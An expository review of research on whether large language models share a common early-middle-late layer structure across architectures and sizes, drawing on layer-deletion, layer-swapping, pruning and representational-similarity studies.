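# Whether the layer-block structure of large language models is consistent across architectures and scales

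## Layers, regions and what it would mean for two models to match

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Almost all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. When researchers delete layers, run some twice, or compare the outputs of different layers, they often find that neighbouring layers behave alike. A region is a contiguous run of layers that behave alike under a particular test. Researchers usually describe an early region that converts tokens into a usable representation, a broad middle region, and a late region that prepares the prediction.

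If this picture carries over from one model to another, someone who knows which layers are safe to remove from the first has a good first guess for the second; otherwise, each model has to be studied separately. The current debate began when David Noel Ng reported in the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) that running seven middle layers of one model twice had taken it to the top of a public leaderboard.

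### From tokens to probabilities

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers known as the embedding. Call this starting state $h^{(0)}$. Each of the $N$ layers then adds an update to it:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_l(h^{(l)})$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the layer computes from it. After the last layer, a final normalisation and a matrix called the unembedding convert $h^{(N)}$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

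Inside $f_l$ there are two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, give the common arrangement, which comes to

$$a = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad f(h) = a + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(h + a))$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current models are pre-norm, as in this formula: they normalise the input to each part and not its output. There are variants. Google's Gemma 2 models normalise the outputs as well, and the Pythia models run attention and the feed-forward network side by side, but both keep the outer equation. A layer is the whole pair, attention plus feed-forward network. (Some authors call the pair a block or a decoder module, and keep "layer" for either half.)

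The running state $h$ is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but through which all the layers communicate. Writing out the recursion shows why.

$$h^{(N)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{N-1} f_l(h^{(l)})$$

The final state is the embedding plus everything the layers added. What one layer adds stays in the state unless a later layer cancels it.

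### Skipping a layer, or running it twice

Skipping layer $l$ means setting $h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)}$. The sum loses one term, and the later terms shift because their inputs have changed. But the next layer still gets a vector of the right length that contains the embedding and all the earlier updates. In a network without the addition, where $h^{(l+1)} = f_l(h^{(l)})$, each layer's output replaces its input, so after a skip the next layer gets a kind of input that never occurred in training.

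Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) demonstrated the difference on image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained a plain 15-layer network and a 110-layer network with additive shortcuts, then deleted one piece at a time without retraining. Deleting any layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deletions hardly changed the residual network's accuracy, apart from a modest loss at the few points where it shrinks the image.

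Their explanation is based on counting paths. Data can pass through each residual module or around it, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths from input to output, and deleting one module leaves half of them. With 10 of the 54 modules deleted, $2^{44}$ paths remained and the error was around 0.2, on a ten-class task where guessing would give 0.9. The evidence that the paths are independent comes mainly from these deletions, because the count alone doesn't prove it when each module computes a non-linear function of the sum of everything before it.

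Language models behave in much the same way, at least as measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

Running a layer twice applies the same function to its own output, so that $h$ becomes

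$$h + f(h) + f(h + f(h))$$

The vector again has the right length, but its contents may not suit the layer, because in training layer $l$ always worked on the output of layer $l-1$ and never on its own output. The additive form makes it possible to repeat layers, but doing so can still reduce accuracy. Lys and colleagues looped every possible run of layers in Gemma-2-2B, with a loop count of three, and accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test fell in every case, sometimes to near chance. Averaging the looped states with the original one removed most of the damage, though the gains they report after that are mostly within the stated error.

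The choice of measure also matters. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that deleting or inserting layers reduced accuracy to zero on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks), so it used multiple-choice tests instead. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank a few options, while a worked solution requires a long sequence of correct tokens. A model may lose the ability to produce such a solution even if its perplexity barely changes.

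### Comparing models of different depth

"Layer 20" means little by itself. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, it lies near the output; in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, it comes before the middle. Relative depth, a layer's index divided by the model's number of layers, puts both on one scale. Layer 20 of 32 lies at 20/32 = 0.625, and layer 50 of 80 lies at 50/80 = 0.625, so the two correspond. (Some authors count layers from 0 and others from 1. In a 32-layer model that moves a layer by 0.03.)

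Comparing models on this scale assumes that a deeper model stretches every region in proportion, which might be false. Suppose that converting tokens into a usable representation takes about five layers, however deep the model is. The early region would then end at 0.16 in a 32-layer model and at 0.06 in an 80-layer one, so the models would look mismatched even though the region spans the same number of layers in both. It seems wise to report each region's boundaries both as relative depths and as layer numbers.

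Three methods supply most of the evidence about where regions lie. Layer ablation, or deletion, removes or bypasses a layer or a block and measures how much the model's performance drops. A block is any contiguous run of layers, written $(i, j)$ for layers $i$ to $j-1$. Layers whose removal lowers performance by about the same amount may belong to the same region.

Layer repetition runs a block of layers more than once with the same weights, usually in a frozen model, whose weights are not changed after training. Researchers try many start and end layers for the block and map where the extra pass helps or hurts.

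To compare representations, researchers run the same texts through one or more models without altering the computation, record the hidden states at each layer, and measure how similar those states are between layers or between models.

Deletion and repetition are causal tests, because the researcher changes the computation and observes the output. Comparison is observational, so it can show that two layers hold similar information but not that either model uses it. The causal tests are also limited, because deleting a layer both removes its contribution and gives the layers above it unfamiliar input, and either could cause a large loss.

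### Four claims about matching

"The regions are the same across models" can mean at least four things, and each asks for more than the one before.

1. Models share the order early, middle, late. An ordinary language model with no distinguishable regions would refute this, and so would a pair of models in which the early layers of one resembled the late layers of the other.
2. The boundaries fall at similar relative depths. Two models that both have the three regions, but with the middle starting at 0.1 in one and at 0.4 in the other, would refute it.
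3. The same multi-layer units exist at corresponding places. A multi-layer unit is a block that supposedly performs one complete operation only when run whole; Ng calls it a circuit. The claim fails if the second model has no such unit at the corresponding depth. It also fails if single layers from the block achieve as much as the whole, since then the first model has no unit either.
4. Matched regions do the same work. Suppose the regions of two models line up, but deleting the middle costs one model its arithmetic and the other its recall of facts. That would refute it.

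Models can share the same order of regions even when the boundaries between them fall at different depths. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied 24 open-weight models. At each layer, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 2,048 texts by comparing hidden states. The lists of neighbours were similar at corresponding depths of different models but differed between depths of the same model. They conclude that models go through a largely shared progression, "stretched and squeezed to fit into different architectures".

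The stretch can be large. In their opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of the ten neighbours of one text, and layers 30 and 40 share six. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so as fractions of total depth the late pair is at 0.94 and 0.95, but the early pair is at 0.31 and 0.48. The example covers only one text and doesn't establish that layer 20 is Gemma's best match for Llama's layer 10, so it can't locate a boundary, but it does show that order and boundaries need separate tests.

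Researchers also have not agreed on how close relative depths must be to count as "similar". In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) divide the stack into four stages, but warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that more than one stage can occur at once. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng writes that he found different boundaries in the second model he scanned.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the layers that transform the representation most in several Qwen3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these layers are towards the early side rather than at the centre, which the paper attributes to the model having fewer layers (although Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36). In the 14-billion-parameter model, they cover a broader range, which the paper attributes to greater depth. These results are reasonable support for a shared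 order but weak support for shared boundaries, because it's hard to think of a shift that explanations of this kind could not explain. A proper test would set a tolerance for such shifts, say a tenth of the stack, before anyone looked at the results.

It is harder to show that two layers do the same work than that they sit at the same place in their models. Many of the neighbours shared by Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 end with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, so the two layers may agree because of a surface feature of web pages. Wolfram and Schein point out that any agreement between them is still striking, but it is weak evidence of what either model does with the information.

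*FNF* (2026), by contrast, finds that models from different training lineages show divergent activation patterns on identical inputs, and likens such models to distinct "neural species". This is evidence against the claim that matched regions do the same work, but it is not decisive. The method is designed to detect whether one model descends from another, so it focuses on differences between lineages. Two models could divide a job differently among their internal units and still do it in the same region.

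### Two questions about size

Size raises two more questions, which are separate. The first is whether functions are more distinct in larger models, with sharper edges between regions and less overlap. Ng suspects they are, and describes smaller models as more entangled. The second is whether some abilities require more layers, so that a shallower model lacks them however wide it is. A 12-layer model could have distinct regions and still lack an ability that takes 40 sequential steps. An 80-layer model could have that ability even if its functions were spread across the whole stack.

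Both questions are hard to answer with ordinary model families because depth, width (the length of the hidden-state vector), parameter count and the amount of training data usually grow together. The four GPT-2 models, for example, have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, and 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters respectively. Width grows too, so a difference between the smallest and largest models could come from depth or width.

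The Pythia family is more useful here. Its 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers, and its 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models both have 32, so within each pair depth stays fixed while the layers get bigger. Comparing models with the same number of parameters but different depths is messier. GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers as Pythia 1.4B at nearly the same parameter count, but the two also differ in their training text and in how they arrange attention and the feed-forward network. GPT-2 XL was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units and probably makes a network more redundant.

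In deletion experiments, removing one layer takes away a twelfth of the layers in GPT-2 Small but a forty-eighth in GPT-2 XL. The larger model could look more robust for that reason alone, even if its layers' functions are no more distinct than the smaller model's. Similarly, Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 tolerates deletion better than Pythia partly because each GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters.

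### Two senses of "generalisable"

A change to a model can be called generalisable if it helps with unrelated tasks at once. Ng's repeated block is the obvious candidate, since he selected it using maths questions and a test of emotional understanding, and the resulting model then topped a leaderboard that combines six other benchmarks. An ability is generalisable in a different sense if the model succeeds on inputs unlike its training data, such as sums with more digits than any in the training text.

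A model can easily show broad gains without succeeding on unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse. A repeated block might raise scores on a dozen tasks that all resemble the training data, while an extra pass through a few layers might let a model add longer numbers than those in its training data but improve nothing else. Researchers can test for broad gains with just a varied set of benchmarks, but to test for success on unfamiliar inputs they need to know what the training data contained. The developers of most open-weight models do not fully disclose this, so the cleanest tests use small models that researchers train themselves.

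## What breaks when layers are deleted or swapped

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a layer is to remove it and run the model. Lad and colleagues did this one layer at a time. The 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 open-weight models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers.

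### Changing one layer at a time

Besides deleting layers, the researchers swapped neighbouring ones, running layer $l+1$ before layer $l$ and leaving the other layers in place. Without retraining, they ran each altered model on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and compared its predictions with those of the intact model.

One measure was agreement, the share of tokens for which both models have the same top guess. Agreement of 72% means that the top guess changed for 28 tokens in 100, whether or not the original guess was right. Another was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

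$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' probabilities for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it also picks up changes in confidence that leave the top guess as it was.

Models with deleted or swapped layers kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range presumably excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Models damaged this way spread their probability thinly over the vocabulary rather than always predicting the same token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle layers, both changes did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting.

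Deleting a layer removes its contribution and gives later layers unfamiliar input. A swap also gives layers unfamiliar input, but both swapped layers still contribute. Since swaps do less damage than deletions, some of the damage from deleting a middle layer probably comes from losing its contribution.

The paper plots agreement and KL divergence for the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and reports accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA for all 16 models. Accuracy follows much the same pattern, with large losses at the two ends of the network and small ones between them. So the order of early, middle and late layers holds across five families under this test, at least for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

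### Layers that a model can't lose

Knock-on effects on later layers don't seem to be the main reason the first layer is so fragile. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that deleting a shallow layer changes the input of every layer after it, so shallow deletions should do more damage whatever the deleted layer does. But the second layer has almost as many layers after it as the first, so deleting it would be nearly as bad if knock-on effects were the main cause, and the tuned-lens experiments found that it wasn't. Knock-on effects also can't explain a fragile last layer, which has no layers after it.

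Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, converting token vectors into the form that later layers use. Deleting it gives every later layer a kind of input it did not receive in training.

The critical part can extend slightly beyond the first layer. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, treat attention and the feed-forward network as separate units and estimate each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For unit $i$ among $n$ units it is

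$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other units and $v(S)$ is the model's performance with only the units in $S$ present. In words, it is the average gain from adding unit $i$ to whatever else happens to be there. This has an advantage over deleting one layer from an intact model. If two layers can each stand in for the other, deleting either one costs nothing and both look useless, but the Shapley value gives them credit, because some of the sets contain neither.

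A few units, which the paper calls cornerstone layers, have far higher values than the rest. Removing one of them can reduce a model to random guessing. In both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, they are the attention and feed-forward units of layer 0 and one later feed-forward unit, in layer 1 of the 8B model and layer 3 of the 70B model. A mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward networks per layer and uses only some of them for each token, has its cornerstones in layers 0 and 3, as Llama 3 70B does.

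Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, so their last cornerstone layers lie at relative depths of 0.03 and 0.04. These depths are close, but both models belong to the same family from one developer, so the mixture-of-experts model is better evidence that the fragile start doesn't depend on a particular design.

### The four stages and the evidence for each

Deletion experiments alone divide the stack into three regions, with early and late layers that are sensitive to deletion and middle layers that tolerate it. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, so the additional division needs evidence from other methods.

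The researchers call the first stage detokenization. Tokens are often fragments, so the model has to join the pieces of a word or a name before it can do much with them. A layer doing this work should attend mostly to nearby tokens. The researchers measured how much attention each layer pays to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens and found a strong bias towards nearby tokens in early layers. This bias weakens with depth. They also found individual attention heads (the parallel units inside a layer's attention) that join word fragments. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one, but doesn't do this for tokens that don't form a word.

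During feature engineering, the second stage, the model works out what words mean in context. The evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on the hidden states of one layer at a time to predict whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. In all five model families, the probes' accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then declines. The plotted values peak at only around 60%, on a task where guessing gives 50%, so the position of the peak is more convincing than its size.

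The study used the logit lens to test whether the model already uses this information to predict the next token. The logit lens passes a middle layer's hidden state through the final unembedding, as if the model ended there. The resulting predictions stay very uncertain through the early and middle layers. Information about meaning is therefore present well before the model's next-token predictions become confident.

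The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint, where the uncertainty starts to fall steadily. Prediction neurons and suppression neurons, which are units in the feed-forward networks, become common at about the same depth. Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives its effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth.

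"Ensembling" is the idea that many prediction and suppression neurons jointly contribute to a prediction. To test it, the researchers chose 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained probes to tell from their activity whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that used a group of neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This is consistent with ensembling, but it shows only that the group carries the information, not that the model combines it in this way.

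In the last tenth or so of the stack, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. The feed-forward networks also write their largest updates here. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening and think that the model is removing features that are no longer needed. They also ran each layer of a five-layer block twice. Doing this in the second half of a model made its final predictions more certain, as extra sharpening would.

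The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls the last stage "residual calibration". The new name seems better because "sharpening", the earlier term, implies that confidence only goes up. But Joshi (2025) examined several open-weight models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and describes a phase in the later layers in which models correct their confidence after settling on an answer.

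### How well the boundaries line up

The boundaries between the stages are fuzzy, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge, and individual tokens may pass through the stages differently. The best-supported boundary is between the second and third stages. The evidence for it comes from a closer look at layer swaps in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. Deletion doesn't reveal this boundary, because removing layers on either side does little damage.

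In the first half of both GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, a feed-forward network moved one place earlier adds something close to what the displaced network would have added there, so neighbouring networks apparently do overlapping work. About halfway through, the similarity drops sharply, and each network keeps adding its own kind of update even when it is moved. Halfway is layer 24 in GPT-2 XL and layer 12 in Pythia 1.4B, so the change follows relative depth rather than layer number, as the second claim about matching models predicts. However, two models are a small sample, and "approximately halfway" is imprecise.

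Other details differ by model family. In the second half of the model, neighbouring layers' attention outputs become more alike in GPT-2 but unrelated in Pythia. Prediction and suppression neurons are five to eight times as dense in the best Phi models as in GPT-2. The paper suggests causes such as GPT-2's greater number of layers, but does not isolate any of them.

Families also differ in how adjacent layers interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that layers systematically counteract part of what the previous layer added in five of the seven major open-weight families they examined. The strength of this effect depends on the previous layer's output. The effect might be one reason deletions do so little harm, since deleting a layer may also remove much of the correction that would have followed it. If so, the two families without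 the effect must tolerate deletions for some other reason, and similar deletion curves can come from different mechanisms.

### Deleting whole blocks

A model might survive the loss of any one middle layer and still fail if it loses several at once. Gromov and colleagues tested this on seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose which block of $n$ layers to delete, they measured how much the hidden state turns between the block's input and its output:

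$$d(h^{(l)}, h^{(l+n)}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_T^{(l)} \cdot h_T^{(l+n)}}{\|h_T^{(l)}\|\,\|h_T^{(l+n)}\|}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the last token of the text, the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole text. The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged the distance over many texts and deleted the block $(l, l+n)$ with the smallest average. They then "healed" the model by briefly training it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

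Deleting larger and larger blocks of layers left accuracy on MMLU nearly flat up to a point, after which it dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. That point depended heavily on the model family.

| Family | Share of layers removed at collapse | Same share of a 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% | 14–18 layers |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 11 layers |
| Phi-2 | 25% | 8 layers |
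| Qwen | 20% | 6 layers |

Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 all have 32 layers, so depth cannot explain why they differ in how much layer deletion they tolerate. Within the Llama-2 family, however, the larger models did tolerate more deletion than the small one. Gromov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have had more training relative to their size, which would leave fewer redundant weights. They list the influence of training as an open question.

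In most models the smallest distances were in the deeper layers, and any block that included the final layer had one of the largest. This again gives a tolerant region followed by a fragile end. But if the removable block sits just below the final layer, it starts at a relative depth of about 0.5 in Llama-2 and about 0.8 in Qwen. That difference is far more than a tenth of the stack, which counts against the claim that boundaries fall at similar depths. The Qwen figure is less certain because these first-generation models also had odd "islands" of similarity among their shallow layers, and the method may have chosen a block there. In the single-layer tests by Lad and colleagues, the later Qwen 2.5 models followed the common pattern.

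Healing makes the boundaries harder to identify. Gromov and colleagues also tried ignoring the distances and deleting the deepest layers except the last. In Llama-2-70B this worked badly before healing, but afterward it did about as well as choosing the block by distance. If a little training can make up for a worse choice of block, a healed model's performance is weaker evidence of which layers the original model relied on.

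At about the same time, *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring each layer by how much it changes its input, a measure called Block Influence, and deleting the lowest-scoring layers. Because each layer gets its own score, the deleted layers don't have to be neighbours, as they do in the method of Gromov and colleagues. Men and colleagues report that this method beat earlier, more complicated ways of shrinking a model, and that non-transformer language models have redundant layers too.

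The two papers give each other only limited support, because both judge a layer by how little it changes the hidden state, and a small change may still matter. If the hidden state grows longer with depth, an update of the same size changes its direction less, so late layers will tend to look idle. *Void in Language Models* (2025) cites a similar explanation, in which pre-norm lets the variance of the hidden state grow with depth and so weakens the deep layers. The more convincing evidence in both papers comes from deleting the layers and measuring the effect on the models' performance.

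### How the results of 2024 have held up

Later work has mostly confirmed that models rely little on their deeper layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping a layer affects the computations of every layer after it. Nearly all layers mattered for predicting the current token, but the layers in the second half hardly depended on one another. Skipping one of them therefore removes that layer's own contribution but leaves most of the later layers' computations intact.

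This describes the tolerant region more precisely than "redundant" does. A layer can be easy to remove because other layers don't depend on its output, even if it contributes something useful. Similarly, if ten people each add a useful sentence to a report without reading the others' sentences, removing one person loses that sentence but doesn't affect the other nine.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the same approach to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It found that models of every size underuse their depth, regardless of how they were trained or how difficult the task was. The paper describes its measures as simple and somewhat unstable, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact depth.

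*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, also reports in its literature review that studies of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek models often find the most redundancy in the middle-to-late layers. For vision transformers, however, it describes patterns that vary with architecture, training method and scale. The regularity in language models might therefore come from their similar designs and training as well as from the transformer itself.

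### Whether removable layers are unimportant

The deeper half of a model may do more than MMLU scores suggest, because removing layers causes damage that MMLU does not measure. In the same paper, Gromov and colleagues found that removing layers barely affected MMLU until the collapse, but the model's loss on ordinary text (its average error in predicting the next token) rose steadily with every layer removed, even after healing.

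One explanation they considered is that the deeper layers matter for reasoning but not for recalling facts. The other is that these layers matter when a model has to write a long answer, because small errors accumulate from token to token.

Small differences per token can add up over a long answer. Suppose an altered model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, the top of the range that Lad and colleagues report, and that its disagreements are independent. The chance that a 100-token answer comes out unchanged is then $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many of the changes would be harmless rewordings, but a single wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

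To distinguish between the two explanations, Gromov and colleagues ran three more tests on Llama-2-70B. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solutions, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers. It also fell immediately on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that involves no writing. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy stayed flat until roughly the point where it usually drops. They took these results as initial evidence that the deeper layers serve reasoning and that long answers do not cause the early drop.

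The MMLU result is weaker than it looks. The intact model scored about 69% when it answered directly and only about 43% when it reasoned first, so the written reasoning wasn't helping and damage to it would hardly show. HellaSwag is also an odd test of reasoning, because picking the most plausible ending to a passage is close to ordinary next-token prediction, which was already known to suffer from deletion. Still, these results contradict the simple rule that multiple-choice scores always survive deletion and written answers never do, since the effect depends on the task as well as the scoring.

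Later work strengthens the case that deeper layers matter for written reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored their written solutions to GSM8K problems. It tested Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Removing middle or deep layers sharply lowered scores in both families. These are roughly the layers that looked most dispensable when Lad and colleagues measured agreement on single tokens. The GSM8K result in *Llama SLayer 8B* also supports the view that deeper layers matter for reasoning.

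Llama and Qwen both lose the ability to do arithmetic when middle or deep layers are removed, which is some evidence that corresponding layers do similar work in different models. It also means that the middle layers seem to tolerate deletion partly because the tests are easy. The first layers are fragile under every measure, but how much the later layers matter depends on the task.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) infers a similar division of labour between layers without deleting any. It compares each layer's output when a model answers quickly with its output when the model reasons first. In both a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the outputs stay similar in the lower layers and diverge in the higher ones. The paper concludes that knowledge retrieval happens in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But a small early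 difference can grow as it passes through later layers, which would produce the same pattern even if no layer specialised in reasoning, so the deletion results are better evidence.

Deleting layers damages a model's written reasoning, and retraining does not easily restore it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that methods that recover even part of the loss typically need billions of training tokens. The retraining that was enough for MMLU used at most 328 million.

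Which layers appear redundant may depend on the test. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* reports that when Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the calibration objective, the quantity a method tries to preserve when it selects layers, different layers of the same Llama and Qwen models looked redundant. If that is right, researchers can compare two models only if they apply the same objective and tasks to both. Gromov and colleagues used one procedure for all seven of their models, so mixed methods did not cause the gap between Llama-2 and Qwen, though another objective might widen or close it.

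## Comparing the layers of different models by their representations and functions

Deletion experiments compare two models only by how much the deletions damage each one. Researchers can also run the same texts through both models and compare the hidden states, but they can't compare them entry by entry. The vectors may differ in length, and even when they don't, there is no reason to expect entry 17 to represent the same thing in both models.

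### Similarity without shared coordinates

Researchers usually compare layers of different models by how each layer places texts relative to one another. If a layer of one model places text A close to text B and far from text C, they can check whether a layer of another model does the same, even if the two models have different widths.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this for every pair of texts. For $n$ texts, let $K$ be an $n \times n$ table in which $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of texts $i$ and $j$ at a layer of the first model, and let $L$ be the same table for a layer of the second. The simplest measure of similarity is the dot product of the two hidden states. Centring then shifts the entries so that every row and column adds up to zero. Writing $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the centred tables,

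$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, so CKA is much like a correlation coefficient between tables. CKA is 1 when the centred tables are proportional and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change the dot products, so it doesn't change CKA either.

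The overlap of nearest neighbours uses less of the information. For each text, it takes into account only which $k$ other texts lie closest. If $U_k(x,f)$ is that set for text $x$ at layer $f$, the score for layers $f$ and $g$ over a collection $D$ of texts is

$$M_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} |U_k(x,f) \cap U_k(x,g)|$$

Take five texts and $k=2$, and suppose for simplicity that each hidden state is a single number.

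| Text | State in model 1 | Two nearest | State in model 2 | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 0 | B, C | 2 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 10 | A, C | 2 |
| C | 3 | A, B | 50 | D, E | 0 |
| D | 7 | C, E | 70 | C, E | 2 |
| E | 8 | C, D | 80 | C, D | 2 |

The lists share 8 of 10 places, so the score is 0.8. The second model's numbers are larger, some by ten times or more, but this does not affect the score. The score is below 1 because text C has moved from one group to the other.

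Whether 0.8 is a high score depends on how much overlap we would expect by chance. With five texts, random lists would share half their neighbours on average. With 2,048 texts and ten neighbours each, they would share about 0.5%, so even a modest score is strong evidence that two layers have something in common.

### The diagonal pattern in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein used that larger setting to compare 24 models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For every pair of models, they compared the last token's hidden state at each layer of one model with that at each layer of the other, and arranged the similarity scores in a grid. In every pair, scores were higher near the diagonal, so a layer's best match tended to be at a similar relative depth. Middle layers matched across models about as well as early and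 late ones. Changing the number of neighbours, even to one, changed the scores, but the diagonal pattern remained.

To test the pattern, the researchers compared the average score inside a band around the diagonal with the average outside it. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so ordinary significance tests would overstate the significance of the pattern. The researchers therefore also compared each grid with versions rebuilt from randomly chosen 5-by-5 patches, which keeps the local similarity but scrambles the diagonal. The p-value was below 0.005 for every pair of models.

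The result is good evidence for a shared order, but the band is too wide to locate boundaries when two models differ a lot in depth. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one $m$, the band contains $n-m+1$ of the deeper model's layers for each layer of the shallower one. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, which have 80 and 32 layers, that is 49 out of 80, so a layer could be far from its proportional position and still count as near the diagonal.

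The grid for those two models suggests that this happens. The early layers correspond almost one to one by layer number, while the long middle of the Llama model corresponds to only a few Mistral layers. Wolfram and Schein report that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match by layer number. They suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, whereas the middle layers may do more optional work that a small model can compress.

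Layer 15 is at relative depth 0.47 in a 32-layer model and 0.19 in an 80-layer one. That gap is much larger than a tenth of the stack, and it's hard to reconcile with the paper's other statement that the best-matching layers are always at similar relative depths. Layer number and relative depth give nearly the same result for models of similar depth, but for models of very different depth, layer number may be the better guide to where the early region ends.

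The diagonal also fades in some places. The late layers of the Llama and Mistral models all resemble one another, so it is less clear which matches which. When one model was given English book passages and the other German translations of them, the scores fell and only a weak diagonal remained. The researchers also compared Gemma-2-9B with the version Google trained further to follow instructions. The two matched at every depth on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts containing instructions. Further training can evidently change how the late layers process one kind of text without changing how they process others.

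### How a few large values can imitate a region

A block of mutually similar layers in such a grid can have a more trivial cause, even though it looks like a region. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found large blocks in the similarity maps of image classifiers. Networks that differed only in their random seed had different blocks. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same researchers traced the blocks to a few dominant inputs.

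One input can dominate CKA. Suppose 99 texts have hidden states of length 1 and one text has a state of length 100. That text's dot product with itself is 10,000. HSIC multiplies matching dot products from two layers and adds up the results, so if the states have these lengths in both layers, the long state's dot product with itself contributes 100 million. Its dot products with the other 99 states contribute at most about 2 million in total, and everything else contributes less than 10,000. (Centring changes the figures a little but not the conclusion.) CKA is therefore close to 1 for any two layers in which that text's state is this much longer than the others, almost regardless of how the layers arrange the other texts.

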